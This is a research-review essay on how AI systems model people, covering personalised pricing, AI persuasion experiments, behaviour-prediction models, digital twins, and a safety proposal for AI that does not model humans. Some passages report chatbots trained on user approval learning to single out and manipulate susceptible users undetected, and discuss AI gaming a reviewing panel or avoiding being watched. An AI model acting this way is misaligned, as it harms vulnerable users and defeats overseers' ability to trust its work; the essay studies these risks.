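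Before seeing a price, each customer answered questions about the company and the job, such as the job's location and whether it came with medical insurance. Dubé and Misra turned the answers into 133 variables and estimated how each kind of customer would respond to different prices. They then tested the results on 5,315 new small firms.

| Price offered | Share that subscribed | Monthly revenue per prospective customer |
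|---|---|---|
| $99 for everyone | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 for everyone | 15% | $37.79 |
| A personalised price, up to $499 | 15% | $41.59 |

About 80% of the total increase came from finding a better single price, which only required the company to know how customers in general respond. Personalised prices added another 10% to revenue, though this result was less certain (p = 0.069). Shortly after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 and kept it there for at least five years.

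The researchers estimated that personalised prices without the $499 limit would bring in 19% more than the best single price, which they put at $327. But about a quarter of those personalised prices were higher than any they had tested, and one was $6,292, so the 19% depends heavily on assumptions about how customers would respond to untested prices. With the limit, the estimated gain was 8%.

Even with all 133 variables, personalised prices would earn only 30% of what the company could get if it knew exactly what each customer would pay, because the questions missed most of the differences between customers. Dubé and Misra also cite an earlier estimate that basing Netflix's prices on subscribers' demographics would raise profits by just 0.8%. People may differ a great deal in what they would pay for Netflix, but their age and income reveal little of that difference.

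With personalised prices, 63% of ZipRecruiter's customers, particularly smaller firms, would pay less than the best single price. But the others would lose so much that customers' total benefit would fall by 25%, or by 2% with the $499 limit. The researchers also tried 62 combinations of the information that customers had provided. None made customers better off in total than the single price did, although Bergemann and colleagues had shown that this was possible in theory. But using all the information left customers slightly better off than using some smaller combinations, so more information didn't always hurt them.

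These customers had a good reason to tell the truth, because the site used the same answers to find them suitable applicants. They also couldn't easily see what others were paying. Personalised pricing might work less well for a shop whose customers could compare prices, lie about themselves or go to a competitor. Dubé and Misra note that customers might also come to resent it, which the experiment was too short to measure.

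### Personal details and political persuasion

Persuasion might seem to depend even more on knowing the individual, since an argument that convinces one person can annoy another. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this on 76,977 British adults. Each person talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their view on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

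The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They gave some models the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. They trained others on conversations that came with these details and demographic and political ones, such as age and party. They also gave the same information to a "reward model" trained to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that personal information added an average of 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and that other changes mattered more. None of the three methods of using personal information added more than 1 point.

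| Change | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using a reward model to choose replies from openly available models | 2.32 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 one | 3.50 |

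The reward model is an example of knowledge about people in general. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. It made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped the most advanced models less, adding 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for choosing between them to matter.

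Even the models without personal information could respond to what each person wrote, and the reward model also took the conversation so far into account. The 0.43 points therefore measure what the extra details added, not the full value of knowing about the individual. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance. Some of that advantage may have come from answering people's particular objections, though the conversations also gave the model more room to argue.

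*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to favour personalisation. In short online debates, 900 people in the United States argued against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent without it of getting participants to agree more with its side. Without the information, its odds were only 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Human opponents did no better when they had the information.

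Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it, but their *Author Correction* (September 2026) reported a calculation error. The odds of persuasion were still 49% higher with the information, but the true difference could plausibly range from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase (P = 0.07). The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal information beat human debaters, but not that the information was the reason.

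So the two sets of experiments may not disagree. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to detect a benefit as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. If the benefit was larger in the debates, that is possibly because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write one or two sentences at each stage. It had to pick an argument, and knowing something about the other person could have helped it choose, whereas a model that can set out many arguments doesn't have to choose the one that will work. The debates also had only three stages, so GPT-4 had less chance to learn about people from what they wrote. Neither team tested these explanations.

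The kind of information a system has about a person may matter as well. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 discussed people's own conspiracy theories with them. Their belief fell by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later. A persuader who knows a person's reasons for a belief can tell which evidence would be relevant, but one who knows only her age and education has to guess. However, the 21% is the effect of the whole conversation, so it doesn't show how much tailoring the arguments to each person contributed. The survey points out that a system with personal information can do anything that a system without it can do, so it is more useful to ask which kind of personalisation helps most, and by how much, than whether personalisation can help.

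### One approach that works on almost everyone

The small benefit of personal details would make sense if roughly the same approach works best on most people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more.

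The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade by providing information. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in replies that averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the systems made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The amount of information seems to explain most of the AI systems' advantage, but the researchers limited length and speed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each mattered.

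Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening were no more successful than those who relied on facts. The AI was also more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues, and significantly so in 45 of the 49 groups of participants the researchers defined by characteristics such as demographics and political views. This shows that one approach can work on a very wide range of people, but not that it was the best possible approach for each of them, since the researchers compared the AI with people and not with a better-informed AI.

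The same method worked for raising money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. After an online conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had discussed an unrelated topic, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The researchers had told the AI to use only one strategy, giving concrete facts about what donations achieve.

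The participants had agreed to take part in a study and were giving away money they had just been promised. Canvassers might do better in person, or with people they already know. The AI's effect in the political conversations also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers found no effect on a new decision about donating.

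Knowing about individuals could still help a persuader decide whom to talk to. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people relatively opposed to its position at the start, but 3.7 points among those relatively favourable. A campaign that can afford only a few conversations would benefit from knowing which people are easiest to move, even if it said much the same thing to all of them. This matters less as conversations get cheaper, although the number of people who agree to talk still limits how many can take place.

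### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A system can also learn to treat people differently without anyone giving it personal details. Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and developers can use these ratings as a reward in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained chatbots this way with simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who responded well to such tactics. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

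A calculation shows why training might favour this. Suppose honest replies get approval from 70% of all users, while manipulative ones get approval from 90% of susceptible users but only 20% of the others.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 70.0% |
| Manipulates everyone | 21.4% |
| Manipulates only the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, training would make it honest. Manipulation raises its approval only if it can recognise who is susceptible. With these figures, more than 71% of the people it manipulates must be susceptible, because each mistake loses it 50 percentage points of approval and each success gains only 20. Identifying people this accurately is much harder than guessing who might prefer a story to facts, but people give the chatbot a lot of evidence when they describe their problems and react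 to its earlier replies.

Developers could easily miss this behaviour. In the example, average approval rises by only 0.4 percentage points. Someone who checked 100 randomly chosen conversations would see about two with susceptible users, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

Simulated users may be easier to tell apart than real people, who may hide their weaknesses or show them only after months of use, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. But nobody had to tell the chatbots which users were susceptible or how to recognise them. A firm that had never collected a profile of anyone and only wanted to please its users could therefore end up with a chatbot that singles out vulnerable people.

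## How well do current AI systems model people, and could that knowledge be withheld?

Williams and Carroll's chatbots used what people wrote to identify which users they could manipulate. A language model already has a lot of knowledge about people in general from its training text when such a conversation starts. Researchers have tried to measure that knowledge, and some have asked whether it would be safer to build AI systems without it.

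### Predicting what people do on average

Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary Americans, asked how each would respond to an experiment's messages, and compared the responses across messages to predict each effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering results.

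GPT-4 was worse at predicting the size of the effects. According to the economist Steve Bickley, its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. This error matters to a government deciding whether a campaign is worth its budget, but less to a fundraiser choosing between two appeals, who only needs to know which will do better.

Newer models can predict the size of effects too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the published plans of economics experiments and compared the models' forecasts with results released later. The median error for GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, was 0.053 standard deviations. If students' marks in an exam have a standard deviation of 10 points, an error of that size is about half a point.

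That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the real effects were also small, so someone who always predicted no effect would often be nearly right. Astra's average squared error was 47% lower than that person's would be, or 62% lower after Vivalt allowed for chance error in the results. An older model, GPT-5.1, had a squared error about 40% higher than Astra's on the same studies. Vivalt left out about half the possible questions because they didn't match a published result closely enough, and it's hard to say whether those would have been easier or harder to forecast.

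Language models are better at predicting the effect of a single factor than at predicting how one factor changes the effect of another, as when a discount attracts new customers but annoys old ones. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on automated interviews, describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions between factors. *Simulating Public Opinion* cites a test in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of field experiments with about 78% accuracy, but did worse on studies about gender and studies conducted outside the West.

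Another way to measure a model's knowledge is to ask how much data it replaces. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, gave language models short descriptions of real Americans and asked for facts about them. One example describes a married 37-year-old engineer in Tennessee and asks whether he owns or rents his home. The researchers also trained ordinary statistical software on data from the same survey, using more and more people until it did at least as well as the language model. The language model's knowledge is worth

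N* = min { N : e(N) ≤ e(LLM) }

people, where e(N) is the software's average error after learning from N people and e(LLM) is the language model's error. This came to about 600 people for home ownership but only about 20 for hourly wages. A firm that wanted to predict wages could therefore do better with a very small survey of its own.

Developers can also improve a model by training it further (fine-tuning it) on records of human behaviour. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, its predictions were 26% closer to the real spread of answers than before fine-tuning. It also outperformed GPT-4o by 13%.

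### A model trained on ten million choices

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The data covered about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

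The researchers scored Centaur on the probability it gave to the choice each person actually made. The table converts these scores into average probabilities (geometric means), so higher figures mean better predictions.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
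| A choice between three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur predicted people's choices better than models psychologists had designed for the purpose in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. Without any training on these experiments, Llama did almost as well on average as the psychologists' models.

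Predicting someone's next choice is easier than imitating a whole session. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why with a task in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap halfway through. Someone who learns this usually sticks with one option, then switches once. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on most trials. But if it has to make the choices itself, it will keep picking the same option even after the payoffs swap.

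Centaur had a similar problem. It predicted people's next choices well, but when Namazova and colleagues let it play by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. It also didn't behave like people in a second task, which tests whether players explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in that task, but the two teams measured exploration differently.

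This weakness would matter to anyone using Centaur to learn how to steer people. Dezfouli and colleagues' system practised on simulated people, who had to produce whole sessions of choices. A system that practised on Centaur might learn tactics suited to people who never change their minds. The weakness would matter less to a system that watches a real person and only has to predict her next choice.

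Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur understood the experiments. They took four tasks on which it had done especially well and deleted the instructions, leaving only the record of what happened. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the choices, it beat those models on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their answers.

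In another version, they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time, and Centaur mostly ignored it. This is weaker evidence against Centaur than the deletions, because the record showed people choosing other letters too, so anyone predicting their next choice would be right to disregard the order. Centaur also did better with the original instructions than in any of the altered versions, so it made some use of the instructions.

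Other critics object that Centaur explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction is not successful explanation. This is a serious objection to Centaur as psychology, but a firm that wants to predict its customers may not need an explanation. Centaur may also help researchers find explanations. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes software that proposed psychological theories and tested them on Centaur's simulated choices. These theories predicted real people better than the standard theories the software started with. The paper warns that the method may fail for experiments unlike those in Centaur's training data.

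### Copies of particular people

Several companies now sell "digital twins", language models that are supposed to answer questions as a particular person would. To make one, a developer gives the model a long record of that person's earlier answers. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), researchers asked more than 2,000 Americans over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and other matters. The twins' answers to held-back questions were 72% accurate. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, and the twins were 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers.

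These figures don't show that the twins captured much about individuals. Suppose half of a group would answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other half would answer 6. A twin that predicts 5 for everybody is always off by one point on a six-point range, which makes it 83% accurate by a common measure. But its predictions don't distinguish the people who would answer 4 from those who would answer 6.

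Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the same group to take part in 19 new studies, asked their digital twins the same questions, and compared the results with those of models that had less information.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
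| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 facts, such as age, income and party | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Those facts and answers to about 500 other questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from knowing how people in general respond. The hundreds of extra answers added almost nothing to accuracy, though they raised the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. A correlation of 0.20 is still low. If answers followed a bell curve, a twin's answer would correctly indicate whether its owner was above or below average about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

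The twins were not especially good at predicting averages either. The gap between their average answer and the real average was typically about a third of a standard deviation, and Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would give about as good an estimate. This fits the finding that GPT-4 is better at ranking messages than at estimating the size of their effects. A model that overestimates everyone's interest in a product by the same amount can still be used to predict which advert will sell more of it.

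An earlier and more encouraging study built twins from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these twins matched people's answers on a large social survey 83% as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again, compared with 74% for models that had only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody outside the project can check how closely the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

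That overlap could explain much of the difference. If someone has talked about her church for ten minutes, it is easier to predict her answer to a survey question about religion, but not much easier to predict whether she would trust a hiring algorithm. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Models given people's earlier survey answers better matched the overall spread of later answers, especially on stable attributes and values, but were still poor at predicting individuals. Netflix's system has an easier task because it predicts what people will watch from what they have watched.

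### Reading traits and beliefs

A system may also learn about people from things they wrote for another purpose. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, Wolfram (2025) used short essays in which 11-year-olds described their hopes for the future. Software trained on the essays estimated the children's cognitive ability about as well as their teachers did, and better than genetic data. Together, the essays, teachers' estimates and genetic data accounted for about 70% of the differences in ability between children and 38% of the differences in how far they eventually went in education.

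That software learned from other children whose results Wolfram already had. A chatbot usually has to judge a stranger without such training, and the evidence on how well it does is mixed. *The AI interviewer* cites research in which language models inferred users' personality traits from ordinary chats better than earlier methods had. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models given a person's writing often guessed nearly the same things they would have guessed about anybody. GPT-4 did better on some traits, which the paper treats as a limited exception.

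A model can also hold information about a user that doesn't appear in its replies. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard showed that they could read a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and wealth from its internal activity. When they altered these estimates, its answers changed. The estimates are closer to a model of the user than the review neuron described earlier, because they affected what the chatbot did for that person.

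Theory-of-mind tests check whether a model can keep track of what people believe. In a typical test, someone puts an object in a box and leaves, and somebody else moves it. The model has to predict where the first person will look. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave a set of these tests to language models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs and hints, but worse at recognising when someone had said something embarrassing by accident, partly because it tended not to commit to an answer.

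Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a model will use what it has worked out. Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024) tested models on short stories. In one, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. Most models correctly answered that she didn't know about the mould, but many predicted that she would complain about it instead of paying. A system with that flaw would have trouble with the earlier case of the postponed exam. These were 2024 models, and current ones may do much better.

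### Why nobody has to teach them this

Meta trained Llama to predict text that people wrote, not to predict psychology experiments. But predicting how a letter of complaint continues is easier with knowledge of what makes customers angry and what they usually ask for, and predicting the next line of a story may require knowing what a character believes. Training therefore rewards a model for such knowledge, even if its developers don't want it to have it.

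Training on human ratings has the same effect. An assistant scores higher if it can predict what raters will like, and raters may like an answer because it is right or because it is confident, polite or flattering.

A developer who wanted an AI without this knowledge would therefore have to change the usual training methods. Making the model refuse certain requests isn't enough. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts that would make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts can still help someone pick the most harmful ones from a list.

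### The case for AI that does not model people

In 2019, some AI safety researchers argued that the field should put more effort into systems that don't model people, mainly because people could check such systems' work more easily. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a city, and a panel reviews the plan. If the AI knows only about transport, a plan that looks good is probably good, but if it also knows what impresses the panel, the plan may look good for that reason instead.

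The difference can be large. In this invented example, half of an AI's plans are good, and the panel approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

| | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Chance that an approved plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that knows only about transport | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| AI that also knows what impresses the panel | 90% | 60% | 60% |

The panel is just as careful in both cases, but its approval is much weaker evidence in the second. The researchers compared this to an exam. A student who has studied the subject and one who has only studied past papers may get the same mark, but the second student's mark is a less reliable measure of what they know.

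They accepted that leaving out a model of people would not entirely remove the problem. If developers keep rejecting plans and adjusting the system until the panel approves, they may end up with a system that happens to fool the panel. They thought this selection pressure would be weaker because each round takes people's time, whereas an AI with a model of the panel can privately test thousands of plans on that model.

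Another reason was that bugs may do more harm in a system that knows what people care about. A coding error at OpenAI once reversed the reward for a language model that was learning from human ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. A bug in a system that only solves puzzles could still be dangerous, but the system would be unlikely to produce what people hate most, because it wouldn't know what that was. Similarly, someone could blackmail an AI that cares about people by threatening to hurt them. The researchers also worried that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

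They also worried about manipulation, which uses much of the same knowledge as helping people. One of them later clarified that he thought people checking a system's internal activity might be able to tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but not whether its thoughts about people were helpful or manipulative. A rule against thinking about people at all would therefore be easier to enforce. He did not think that a system that models people would suddenly start manipulating them.

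### Oversight teaches a system about its overseers

The proposal's supporters conceded from the start that most useful tasks are hard to specify without referring to what people want. An AI can prove a theorem without knowing anything about people, but a good transport network is one that suits the people who use it. They also acknowledged that even puzzles carry some information about whoever set them, and that if a company withheld knowledge of people from its systems, those systems might be unable to compete with everyone else's.

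A further problem came up in a later debate between a supporter and a critic. Developers can train an AI by rewarding only its results or by also judging how it reached them. Software can check some results without human judgment, such as whether a program runs. But people have no formula for good reasoning, so they have to rely on their own opinions to judge it. The system can then learn from those judgments what people notice, find convincing and miss.

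So the developers of an AI for physics would have to choose between two risks. Supervising its reasoning teaches it about its supervisors, but an unsupervised AI may develop ways of thinking that the developers can't follow and that work for reasons they never intended. The supporter agreed that both risks were real and wasn't sure which was worse. He wanted researchers to study both because so few were working on AI without models of people. The critic thought that supervision was much more likely to succeed, and that what an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task. Supervision might add a lot to what a physics system knows about people, but hardly anything to what a marketing system knows.

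They also disagreed about how long an AI would stay ignorant of people. An AI that knows nothing about people can't plan to deceive them. But if it became far more capable than people and wanted more resources, it would have a reason to find out who controlled those resources, and it might learn quickly. The critic thought leaving out models of people could help with a system somewhat more capable than humans, but he would be more afraid of such a system at much higher levels of ability, because nobody would have taught it to care about people either.

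The supporter intended the restriction to be temporary. He imagined using a scientific AI to develop a technology, such as accurate brain scanning, that would make the rest of the problem easier. The critic doubted that anyone could get from a scientific breakthrough to a safe world without an AI that could predict how society would respond. The plan would also require either a single developer with a large lead or an agreement that nobody else would build the more useful kind of AI in the meantime.

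### What developers can remove

Experiments have shown that developers can keep some kinds of knowledge out of a language model. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute removed text relevant to biological weapons from training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models did no worse at unrelated tasks, and the knowledge was hard to put back, even with 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. Attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model were much easier to undo. In 2026, Neel Rathi and Alec Radford did something similar with medical knowledge, and found that removing individual words and phrases did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents.

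These experiments removed knowledge of diseases and weapons. Neither tried to remove knowledge of how people behave, which would be a much bigger job. Material on biological weapons is a small part of the internet, and a filter can recognise most of it by its subject. Information about human behaviour appears in novels, news, reviews, emails and discussions of football, so a developer who removed all of it would have to throw away most of the text from which models learn language.

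The developer could instead start with a small set of approved material, such as mathematics, physics papers and computer code. But even this would contain information about people. Code that displays the message "Are you sure you want to delete this?" suggests that users make mistakes and regret them. The times when programmers save their work show when they sleep and which days they take off. A safety standard for chairs gives a good idea of what people weigh. A capable system could combine these clues, but it would still be far from knowing how a particular engineer would react to a lie.

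The system might not need to get that far, since just knowing when the staff are asleep would help it avoid being watched. The restriction would also fail if the system could read about people later. The models without knowledge of biological weapons could still use such information when someone included it in a question. Anyone could likewise give the system a psychology textbook, or teach it about people by chatting with it every day. A developer would therefore have to control the system's training data, and also what it reads and whom it deals with after training.

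A system with restricted knowledge of people could still do valuable work. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, predicts the shapes of proteins without needing to know about people. Other programs have mastered Go by playing against themselves, and software can check a proof or a circuit design without human judgement. But the restricted system couldn't teach a child, comfort a patient, settle a dispute or work out what a customer meant by a vague request. Developers also couldn't use it to warn people that another system was manipulating them. Gorman and Armstrong favour almost the opposite approach for systems that deal with people. They would teach these systems human preferences directly, so that the systems don't just learn to exploit human errors.

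Withholding information about individuals is more practical than withholding knowledge of people in general, because a firm can decide not to store or use personal information. For some purposes, the firm would lose very little by doing this. Peng and colleagues' twins were no more accurate when given hundreds of a person's answers than when given 14 basic facts about them, though a firm running a recommender would lose much more without its users' histories. A chatbot with no record of past conversations would still learn about its user from the current one, because people have to explain their problems to get help with them.
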